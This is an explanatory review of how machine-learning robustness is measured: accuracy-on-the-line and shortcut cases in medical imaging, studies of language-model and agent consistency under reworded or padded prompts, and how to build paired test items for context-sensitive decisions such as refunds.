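tube clue = k × y + noise with variance v

The number k is the strength of the link between tubes and the diagnosis. One model diagnoses from the sign of the lung clue alone. Its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, at any hospital, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Another model adds the two clues and uses the sign of the sum, which gives it an accuracy of

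Φ((1 + k)/√(1 + v))

At the training hospital, k and v are both 1, so the model that uses the tube scores 92.1% and ranks first. At a new hospital it does worse than the lung-only model if

1 + k < √(1 + v)

With v still at 1, this means that k has to fall below about 0.41.

| Link between tube and diagnosis (k) at the new hospital | Lung clue only | Lung and tube clues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
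| 0.7 (somewhat weaker) | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.2 (much weaker) | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| −0.5 (reversed) | 84.1% | 63.8% |

In the top two rows, the model with the higher standard accuracy also has the higher shifted accuracy. A researcher who plotted the two models would see a rising line and might conclude that shortcuts are harmless. In the bottom two rows, the line falls. It also falls if k stays at 1 but v rises above 3, for instance because tubes have become much harder to see.

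ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits coloured so that colour helps to predict the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version with three groups of images, where the link between colour and label in the first two groups is reversed in the third. Ordinary methods kept a high accuracy in the first two groups but did badly in the third, so testing on only the first two would have missed the problem.

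Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived their own conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and concluded that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audited datasets from two widely used collections of robustness benchmarks, DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are misspecified for testing reliance on shortcuts. If shortcuts still work in the test data, avoiding them brings no advantage, which would help explain why *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that careful standard training matched the special robustness methods it compared.

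The argument about what these datasets can show is convincing, but "misspecified" applies to only one use of them. A wildlife researcher can learn how a classifier will do at new camera sites by testing it on images from new sites, whether or not the test set contains a reversed shortcut.

A rising line also doesn't rule out misspecification, because the line depends on which models are in the plot. Suppose two models both add the clues, but the second has a stronger lung clue, equal to 1.5 × y plus noise. They score 92.1% and 96.1% at the training hospital, and 63.8% and 76.0% at a hospital where k is −0.5. The reversed shortcut greatly reduces both models' accuracy, but the model with the higher standard accuracy still does better. The line can reveal the shortcut only if the plot includes models that differ in how much they use it.

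A missing or falling line does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that noisy data and nuisance features, which have no bearing on the answer, can together be enough to make the relationship negative. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and Koyejo's team advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Researchers who follow that advice should still find out why the line is absent.

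### Finding the images that an average hides

Some test sets contain the harmful cases, but too few to affect the average much. For example, a test set might have 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 900 of which show a chest tube used to treat the collapse. One model detects 98% of the cases with a tube and 30% of those without, for a total of 912. Another detects 90% of both, for a total of 900. The first model ranks higher, although it misses 70 of the 100 untreated patients and the second misses only 10.

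If someone has recorded which X-rays show a tube, it is easy to score the two groups separately. Usually nobody knows in advance which feature to record. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, designed a method called OODSelect that searches for such groups using only the models' right and wrong answers. It works as follows:

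1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same data. For the image datasets, the researchers used between 944 and 4,200 models.
2. Measure each model's standard accuracy, and record for every shifted image whether each model classified it correctly.
3. Choose how many shifted images to select, say S of them.
4. Give every shifted image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent, a method that improves a solution in small steps. The aim is to make the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy on the selected images as low as possible.
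5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search, and repeat for other values of S.

In step 4 the method minimises

correlation(standard accuracy, accuracy on selected images) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the number of selected images close to S, and λ determines how strictly. The weights can take values between 0 and 1 because searching every possible selection would be impractical, but they tend to end up near 0 or 1.

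Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse relationship. The next table shows the largest selection that met this standard in each image dataset. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Shifted images | Largest inverse selection | Share of all shifted images | Pearson, all images | Pearson, selection | Spearman, selection |
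|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from a new collection (VLCS) | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera-trap photographs, new location | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

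Only the chest X-rays pass the halfway mark. For the sketches and hospital 5, the Spearman correlation on the selected images is positive, so a few extreme models probably account for the negative Pearson correlation. On a smaller selection of 15,000 images from hospital 5, both correlations are clearly negative. For the sketches, both reach −0.3 only on a selection of 20 images. The researchers say their conclusions are the same under either measure, which holds for the X-rays but not for every dataset.

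In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of pooling different kinds of images. In the conference version, they write only that it "can be", and the table supports this more cautious wording.

### Could the search succeed by chance?

Even the camera-trap set, with about 6,000 images, has an enormous number of possible subsets, so a search for one with a negative correlation seems bound to succeed whether or not any shortcut exists.

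The researchers searched and tested with different models; using the same ones would have made that objection fatal. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results, and the remaining 20% for the figures they report. A subset that merely fitted accidents in the first group's answers should lose its inverse relationship in the last group. In a stricter test on the X-rays, they assigned whole families of models to either the search or the test, so that the two might use different kinds of network. The inverse relationship weakened but did not disappear.

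They also compared their selections with random ones. The correlation was 0.90 on 1,500 random camera-trap images and −0.40 on the selected images. When they ran the search separately for different sizes, the selections overlapped more than random ones would. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the larger and more clearly negative results.

The researchers searched and tested on the same images, so the images had no such safeguard. The results show that new models of a similar kind have trouble with these particular X-rays, but not whether a similar share of next year's X-rays from the same institution would be difficult for them. To find that out, researchers would need a rule for recognising the difficult images without looking at the models' answers.

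Labelling errors could also produce an inverse relationship that holds up on new models. If a healthy X-ray is labelled "finding", a model that correctly reads it as healthy is marked wrong and one that misreads it is marked right, so better models would score lower on mislabelled images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues try to rule this out by looking at the images that most models get wrong, where they expect labelling errors to collect. They report correlations near zero, which is true of most of their datasets, but the correlation was −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and −0.51 on the 500 hardest images from hospital 5. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so labelling errors may account for part of the effect there.

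The size of a selection can also overstate how often better models do worse. In a set of 1,000 shifted images, for example, every model might get 600 right, while the better models do worse on another 100 and better on the remaining 300. The first two groups form a selection of 700 images with a perfect inverse relationship, because images that every model gets right don't affect the order of the models. That selection covers 70% of the images, but the better models do worse on only 10%. The 77% figure for chest X-rays is likewise an upper limit on how widespread the problem is, and the loss in accuracy on the selected images matters as much as their number.

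To find out what the selected X-rays had in common, the researchers compared their labels with those of the full set. The label "Pleural Other", which covers certain abnormalities of the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of the selection and 61% of the full set. The selection also differed in sex, race and the presence of support devices. These differences make it less likely that the selection is arbitrary but do not identify the shortcut. For the natural images, the researchers had language and vision models suggest descriptions. Those for the camera-trap images included frost and motion blur, but the researchers found the method too inconsistent to rely on.

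### Reading a straight line

When the points on a plot of standard accuracy against accuracy on a shifted test set lie close to a rising line, models with higher standard accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on the shifted set. This helps someone choose between a weak model and a much stronger one, if they expect a similar shift. It helps much less near the top of a leaderboard, where the models' scores are close together.

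Suppose the models scatter around the line from the first example with a standard deviation of 2 points. If their shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points overall, the line still accounts for about 97% of the variance. The two leaders have standard accuracies of 90% and 90.5%, for which the line predicts shifted accuracies of 81.7% and 82.6%. If the deviations from the line are independent and normally distributed, the second-placed model will be better on the shifted images about 38% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty copies of ResNet-50 were an extreme case because their ImageNet scores were nearly equal.

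The line also depends on which models it is fitted to. In Miller and colleagues' camera-trap results, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so fitting a single line to both groups would have given misleading values of effective robustness.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found the same limit when they tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can classify images without training on the benchmark. On the selections where ordinary classifiers had shown inverse correlations, these models showed positive ones, from 0.62 to 1.00 depending on the dataset. The researchers warn against taking this as proof of robustness. As far as anyone knows, the models' training data may have included both the standard and the shifted images, since many of the datasets are public, or neither. Either way, the two axes lose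 their usual meaning. A buyer comparing products whose makers don't disclose their training data has the same problem, and would need to test each product on images with the change that matters.

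## Checking whether higher scores bring robustness in language models and agents

The image studies mostly changed where the pictures came from. With language models, researchers more often keep the question but reword the instructions, put unrelated text before the question, or make a software tool return its data in a different format. A robust model keeps its answer in all these cases. Recent studies disagree about whether models with higher main scores are more robust. They compare different things, and some of their measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set of answers.

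### Consistency and accuracy across tasks

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, make the strongest case that higher scores bring robustness. They argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered the task, without separate work on robustness. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The datasets ranged in difficulty from IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

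Each model answered every question in 24 versions. These combined two prompt wordings, two or four worked examples, three levels of noise (none, spaces replaced by another character, or a random string at each end) and two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The researchers counted a question as consistent only if all 24 answers were the same, whether right or wrong.

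Plotting consistency against accuracy gives 54 points, one for each model on each dataset. They lie close to a line with a slope of 1.05, and accuracy accounts for 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, because it is likely to improve with accuracy. They also suggest that models may already be reliable enough for sensitive uses on older tasks that researchers have abandoned as too easy.

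An accurate model will give some consistent answers by luck, so the researchers calculated how many to expect. A model with a 0.97 probability of being right on each version, independently of the others, will be right on all 24 with probability 0.97²⁴, or about 0.48. At 92% accuracy the figure is 0.14, and at 80% it is 0.005. The models' consistency exceeded this chance baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 on BoolQ.

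The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes that every question is equally hard. A model that gets 97 of 100 questions right in every version, and repeats its wrong answers to the other three, has 97% accuracy and 100% consistency. Consistency will exceed the baseline on any dataset that mixes easy and hard questions, since the errors fall mainly on the hard ones. The excess therefore shows that errors cluster on particular questions, but it is little evidence of how a model handles changes to borderline questions.

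Near-perfect accuracy mathematically guarantees consistency on most questions. If a model answers 24 versions of each of 100 questions with 99% accuracy, it gets 24 of 2,400 answers wrong. Even if each error falls on a different question, the model is still consistent on 76 questions. At 97% accuracy, the guarantee drops to 28 questions, and below about 95.8% it disappears. Models score well below that level on most benchmarks still used to rank them.

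### Comparing models on the same task

The 92.4% figure pools six datasets of very different difficulty, whereas a leaderboard compares models on the same data. Average accuracy in the study ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, while the nine models scored within two points of each other on IMDB. About 87% of the variance in the published accuracies is between datasets, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. The line therefore mostly shows that models are more consistent on easier tasks.

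Even if the more accurate models were no more consistent than the others on the same dataset, accuracy could account for up to 87% of the variance in consistency. The reported figure is higher, so accuracy and consistency must also have been somewhat related within datasets.

This relationship is too loose to predict how much models with similar scores will differ in consistency. The paper gives the example of two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. On BoolQ their accuracies were one point apart, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, they differed by six points in accuracy and 40 points in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat such differences between models as a modest effect compared with the overall trend, but for someone choosing between these two models, the difference matters far more than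 the trend.

The published slope and variance imply that models typically lie 5 to 6 points of consistency from the line. If these deviations are independent and normally distributed, then when two models differ by one point of accuracy, the less accurate one will be more consistent about 45% of the time.

The paper also draws on ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, whose results allow a direct comparison of models on one dataset, WikiTableQuestions. ToRR measures robustness as 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on different versions of the same question. On WikiTableQuestions, 14 models scored between 62% and 92%, and the correlation between score and robustness works out at 0.98. Among the ten best models, whose scores span only seven points, the correlation is 0.77. This is better evidence for the paper's claim than the pooled line, although the models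 date from 2024 or earlier.

On FinQA, another ToRR dataset, the same calculation gives a correlation of −0.11, but excluding one model, Llama 3.1 8B, raises it to 0.61. That model had the lowest accuracy of the 14, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 0.63, presumably because a model that fails on every version of a question has a perfectly stable score.

The main experiment also doesn't show how much of the inconsistency came from the changes to the prompt. Both temperatures were above zero, so a model could have given different answers to an identical prompt, and the 24 versions include no exact repeats that would show how often this happens. The researchers found that no single factor, such as the wording or the noise, had more than a tiny effect on average accuracy, and they interpret the changes as interchangeable sources of noise.

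Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, which customers can use only through the maker's service. They changed prompts only lightly, without altering their meaning, and warn that the results may not extend to changes in meaning or to models that use tools.

### Irrelevant text and single answers

Average accuracy can change little even when results on single questions change a lot. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested for this by putting made-up words of random letters in front of benchmark questions. The words took up about 10,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and contained nothing that could help or mislead a model about the subject.

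The researchers used up to 500 questions from each of four datasets: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice after each of ten different texts. For each question the researchers computed

change = share of right answers with added text − share without it

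and from these changes they derived two measures:

- **Instability** is the average size of the change over all questions, ignoring its sign.
- **Worst-tail Degradation** is the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions that the added text harmed most.

Suppose added text lowers a model's accuracy from 100% to 20% on five of 100 questions, raises it from 20% to 100% on another five, and leaves the rest unchanged. Average accuracy does not change. Instability is 8%, because accuracy changes by 80 points on ten of the 100 questions. Worst-tail Degradation is 40%, because accuracy drops by 80 points on five of the worst ten questions and stays the same on the other five.

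Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy on a question. The researchers therefore estimated this noise floor from the answers without added text and subtracted it. The table gives the adjusted results for MMLU-Pro, with the models ordered as a leaderboard would rank them.

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (%) | Worst-tail Degradation (%) |
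|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |

Accuracy rank is a poor guide to the last two columns, Instability and Worst-tail Degradation. The most accurate model has the second-highest Instability. The second most accurate, gpt-5.4, scores a point higher than gpt-5.5, but its losses on the worst-affected questions are more than twice as large. Across all four datasets, the highest Instability was 4.9% for gpt-5.5, 6.2% for gpt-5.4 and 11.3% for Mistral-Large-3. The highest Worst-tail Degradation was 12.2% for gpt-5.5, 26.2% for gpt-5.4 and 53.2% for Mistral-Large-3.

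Added text sometimes changed average accuracy too. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on SimpleQA by 5.9. In most cases, though, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the model would have looked robust to anyone who compared only its average scores with and without the added text.

Instability may understate the problem because the researchers average over the ten texts before taking the size of the change. If one text raises a model's accuracy on a question and another lowers it by the same amount, the changes cancel out and the question counts as unaffected.

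Adding text changed accuracy on different questions for different models, so questions that are fragile for one model may not be fragile for another. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes in accuracy averaged 0.00. The researchers also compared the 10% of questions on which each model lost the most accuracy. For an average pair of models, 9% of the questions on either list were on both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A question's ambiguity didn't predict the changes, but a model's own uncertainty did to a modest extent. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without added text, though in no particular direction.

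Made-up words are an artificial test, and the researchers repeated it on gpt-5.4 with random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions and answers from the same dataset. All of these also produced Instability. The earlier questions and answers produced the most, and they resemble a long chat in which the user changes the subject. Length also mattered, although even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect.

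The table probably exaggerates the risk for models that people use with reasoning on, which means the model writes text to work through a problem before it answers. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level if it could not be turned off. When they let gpt-5.4 reason even a little, its Instability and Worst-tail Degradation both fell sharply. Asking gpt-4.1 to work step by step cut its Instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its Worst-tail Degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. But raising the reasoning level from medium to high did not reduce Worst-tail Degradation for gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5, and losses on some questions remained large.

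The study also followed models through training and found that the main score and robustness sometimes moved in opposite directions. Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. For the open model Qwen3.5-9B, this later training raised MMLU accuracy from 72.5% to 73.8%, but it also raised Instability from 3.7% to 6.3% and Worst-tail Degradation from 13.7% to 21.3%. For gemma-4-12B, accuracy rose by 20 points, and Worst-tail Degradation rose from 24.5% to 40.7%.

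The Gemma result is harder to interpret because a model can't lose accuracy on questions it already gets wrong, so one that improves by 20 points has more accuracy to lose. This explains little of the change in Qwen, whose accuracy barely moved. Two models are too few to show that such training generally makes models less robust, but they show that a developer can raise the main score and lower robustness in the same step.

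### Agents

An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as searching the web or changing a booking. An error in one step can affect all the later ones, so stability matters more for an agent than for a model answering quiz questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

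| Dimension | Question | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Five runs of each task, comparing results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result |
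| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model's review of each run |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and issues refunds or changes bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

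For robustness they made three kinds of change. They reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the names and formats that the tools used. The robustness score is

robustness = min(accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, 1)

averaged over the three kinds. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

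Across models released over two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, and the size of the drop varied a good deal between models.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, has the full scores. It covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not yet Claude Opus 4.8. The team found the first two no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, Princeton's *Agent* page gives accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on the two benchmarks and robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97. Readers can also use the tracker's figures for all 15 agents to check whether agents with higher accuracy score higher on reliability, which is closer to what a buyer would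 ask.

| Reliability score | Correlation with accuracy, 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness, all three kinds | 0.31 |
| Robustness to rewording only | 0.12 |

Overall reliability correlates closely with accuracy. This is consistent with the finding that reliability lags behind, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the gains. The least accurate agent in the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. Reliability rises by only 0.16 as accuracy rises by 63 points. Part of this lag comes from the scale, since an agent that fails most of its tasks already scores 0.69 and has little room to gain.

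The predictability score explains most of the strong correlation, and the link is partly built in. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 90% after every task. Its predictability score is

1 − (p × 0.1² + (1 − p) × 0.9²)

where p is its accuracy. With 30% accuracy it scores 0.43, and with 80% it scores 0.83, although it is no better in the second case at knowing when it has failed. The team measures that ability separately and calls it discrimination. It improved on τ-bench in newer models, but not noticeably on GAIA.

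The tracker provides little evidence that more accurate agents are also more robust. One agent with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.96 for robustness to rewording, and another with 52.8% scored 0.76. The observed correlation between accuracy and robustness was 0.31, but with only 15 agents, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

Rabanser and colleagues divide by normal accuracy to separate robustness from capability, but the two are still not independent. If a change cuts every agent's odds of success by 30%, an agent with 90% accuracy drops to 86.3%, a ratio of 0.96, while an agent with 20% accuracy drops to 14.9%, a ratio of 0.74. The odds fell by the same proportion, but the more accurate agent gets a much better robustness score. This makes a positive correlation between accuracy and robustness more likely, so the weak correlation in the tracker is even more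 striking. Effective robustness, which compares a model with others of the same accuracy, would avoid the problem, but 15 agents are too few to fit a reliable line.

The team also corrected two mistakes that make its earlier figures less reliable. Its preprint gave an agent no credit for consistency on any task where the five runs did not all agree. The final version uses (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeed, so a task with four successes in five scores 0.36. The second mistake was in GAIA, where agents could find the answers in a file in their own folder or on websites that copy the benchmark. These leaks could raise both accuracy and robustness scores, because rewording a question hardly affects an agent that looks up the answer. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the common copies.

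Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway by arguing that this is certain only at perfect accuracy. The arithmetic of the 24 versions supports them, but it also points to a weakness in their consistency score, which counts repeated failure as consistent. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistent results, higher than most of the agents that succeed far more often.

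### One set of answers, different verdicts

The three studies measure robustness so differently that a model can look perfect in one and poor in another. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, always getting 60 right and always giving the same wrong answer to 10. Of the other 30, adding irrelevant text lowers its chance of being right from 90% to 60% on 15 and raises it from 60% to 90% on the other 15.

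A second model is identical except that the text has no effect on it. It has a 75% chance of answering each borderline question correctly, with or without the text. Each model answers every question 12 times with the text and 12 times without.

| | Accuracy ratio | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation | All 24 answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text changes the borderline answers | 1.00 | 9% | 30% | 70% |
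| Text has no effect | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The table leaves out sampling noise. With only 12 answers in each condition, the second model's Instability would come out at about 4% before correction. Rabanser and colleagues' ratio can't distinguish the two models, because gains and losses cancel out. Some tasks could therefore have become much harder and others easier even where most agents got near-perfect scores, for failing tools and altered formats. Strict agreement, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use, can't distinguish the models either, because it counts random variation in the same way as an effect of the text. Only Zhang and colleagues' measures distinguish them, but these require many repeated answers to every question.

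Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that robustness depends heavily on how hard the task is, but Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness to failing tools and altered formats hardly varied between GAIA's three levels of difficulty. The choice of measure also helps to explain this contradiction. Rabanser and colleagues divide by normal accuracy, which removes much of the effect of difficulty, while the strict agreement measure used by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues keeps it. The kind of change matters too, since robustness to rewording, which both studies tested, varied more across GAIA's levels than robustness to the other changes.

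The pooled evidence is most useful to someone deciding which tasks to give a model they already have. If the model scores 97% on one task and 60% on another, it will very probably be more consistent on the first. Someone choosing a model for a particular task needs to compare models within a dataset. In that comparison, a large gap in accuracy is a reasonable sign of a gap in consistency, as the WikiTableQuestions results suggest. A gap of a point or two, as between gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, is almost no evidence of which model is more consistent.

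### Context that should change the answer

None of the changes in these studies affect the right answer, so the studies don't test whether a model revises its answer when the context requires it. A model that ignored everything except the final question would get perfect scores for Instability and Worst-tail Degradation, however often it missed context that mattered.

Reasoning reduces Instability, but it is unclear why. It might help a model work out which parts of the context matter, or it might only make the model's calculations less error-prone. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Without reasoning, calculation errors made up 62% of the errors that added text introduced into gpt-5.4's answers on MMLU-Pro. At the highest reasoning level, calculation errors largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

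τ-bench comes closer to testing the missing half, because an agent has to use what the customer says, the booking records and the airline's rules to reach the right result. Its main score therefore rewards some use of relevant context directly. But a single success rate mixes this ability with many others, including arithmetic: wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the safety review. An agent that forgets the customer's earlier request and one that miscalculates the refund both simply fail the task. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to change the request, keep everything else the same, and check whether the agent's action changes with it.

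## Building an auxiliary validation set for context-sensitive behaviour

Paired items are two versions of one test item that differ in one controlled detail, such as a date in a customer's message. An auxiliary validation set for context-sensitive behaviour needs both relevant pairs, where the difference should change the answer, and irrelevant pairs, where it should not.

### State the requirement

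Suppose a shop wants a language model to decide refund requests. "The model understands context" is no use as a requirement, because no answer the model could give would contradict it. A requirement that a test can falsify would be:

*The model makes the decision that the refund policy requires both before and after one detail of the request changes, in at least 90% of pairs where the detail matters to the policy and at least 90% of pairs where it does not.*

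The shop should settle on 90%, or whatever figure the consequences of a mistake justify, before it tests any model. Otherwise it could easily pick a figure that its favourite model happens to reach.

The requirement is that the model make the right decision, not just a different one. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) shows that a model's decisions can change with the content without being right. Seven language models all responded to the content of the test items and did not just favour one answer option, yet the paper concludes that their choices were indistinguishable from random ones.

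### Decide what counts as context

In the refund case, the policy determines which details are relevant. Many tasks have no such rule, so whoever builds the set has to choose a definition of context, and that choice can change which model scores highest.

*Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes three steps for choosing the examples. The builder finds extra information about each example, turns it into a yes-or-no rule for what is out of context, and keeps the test examples that satisfy the rule. Madras and Zemel tried two rules on one collection of everyday photographs, where the task was to say whether an object such as a cow was present.

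One rule used the other objects in the picture. For an object Y and a possible context C, they calculated

A(C, Y) = average of (area of C − area of Y) over training photographs that contain Y

and counted C as context for Y if the result was above 0.05. Grass came out as context for cows, and roads as context for cars. A cow with no grass is then a "hard positive", and a field of grass with no cow is a "hard negative".

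The other rule used the gist of the scene, as described by the five captions that came with each photograph. The researchers converted the captions into lists of numbers, averaged them, and compared the result with the average for training photographs that contained the object. Under this rule, a photograph with a cow is a hard positive if its captions are unlike those of the training photographs with cows, and a photograph without a cow is a hard negative if its captions are similar to them.

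The rules selected different pictures. Cows standing on pavement were hard under the object rule but not the caption rule, since the cows were still the subject of the photograph. White cows on grass behind a giraffe were hard only under the caption rule.

The researchers then compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group of training examples the model handles worst. Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen hard photograph that contains the object above a randomly chosen hard one that doesn't. Waterbirds is an artificial test made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds.

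| Test set | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 |
| Object rule, average of 12 objects | 0.865 | 0.911 |
| Caption rule, average of 12 objects | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| Object rule, surfboards only | 0.939 | 0.960 |
| Caption rule, surfboards only | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Group DRO's average lead under the caption rule is half its lead under the object rule, and for surfboards the order reverses. This is probably because group DRO was trained with labels for each object and its strongest context, so the object rule tested it on the kind of context those labels covered. These classifiers date from 2021, but the definition of context can affect rankings of newer models too. If two definitions are both reasonable, it is worth building a small validation set for each before trusting either ranking.

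### Write both kinds of pair

Here is one original request with an edit of each kind. All three versions use the same policy: "Customers may return unworn items for a refund within 30 days of arrival."

| Version | Customer's message | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | My shoes arrived on 2 March and I haven't worn them. My belt arrived on 5 March. Today is 20 March. Can I return the shoes? | Refund |
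| Relevant change | My shoes arrived on 2 February and I haven't worn them. My belt arrived on 5 March. Today is 20 March. Can I return the shoes? | No refund |
| Irrelevant change | My shoes arrived on 2 March and I haven't worn them. My belt arrived on 5 February. Today is 20 March. Can I return the shoes? | Refund |

Both edits replace one "March" with "February". A model can treat them differently only by working out which date belongs to the shoes.

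Matching the edits in this way guards against the common mistake of treating a model's general sensitivity to wording as sensitivity to the edited detail. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. For their main comparisons, they made sure the rewording and the targeted edit changed almost the same share of the text. They then rechecked an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were still significant, and a 5% threshold would produce about six by chance. The method can find real effects, since it did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

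Half of the relevant pairs should go from "refund" to "no refund" and half the other way, because models can be much better in one direction than the other. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. Their benchmark, MedPIC-Bench, has 89 pairs of questions in which a detail about the patient decides whether a drug warning applies. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, was right on 57.7% of the questions that tested whether it would apply a warning, but on only 7.4% of those that tested whether it would drop one. It answered both questions correctly in 3.4% of pairs. The best of the 28 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%, and the average was 20.0%.

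These pairs all change the right answer, so they would not expose a model that changes its mind at every new detail.

### Where the method comes from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that a single sound can change a word's meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea into a general way to test language models. A contrast set is a small group of items that an expert makes by lightly editing one item from an existing test set, usually so that the right answer changes. One original item reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events.

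A model is "consistent" on a contrast set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. The researchers wrote sets for ten datasets, four of which appear below. For each dataset, they tested a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistent sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
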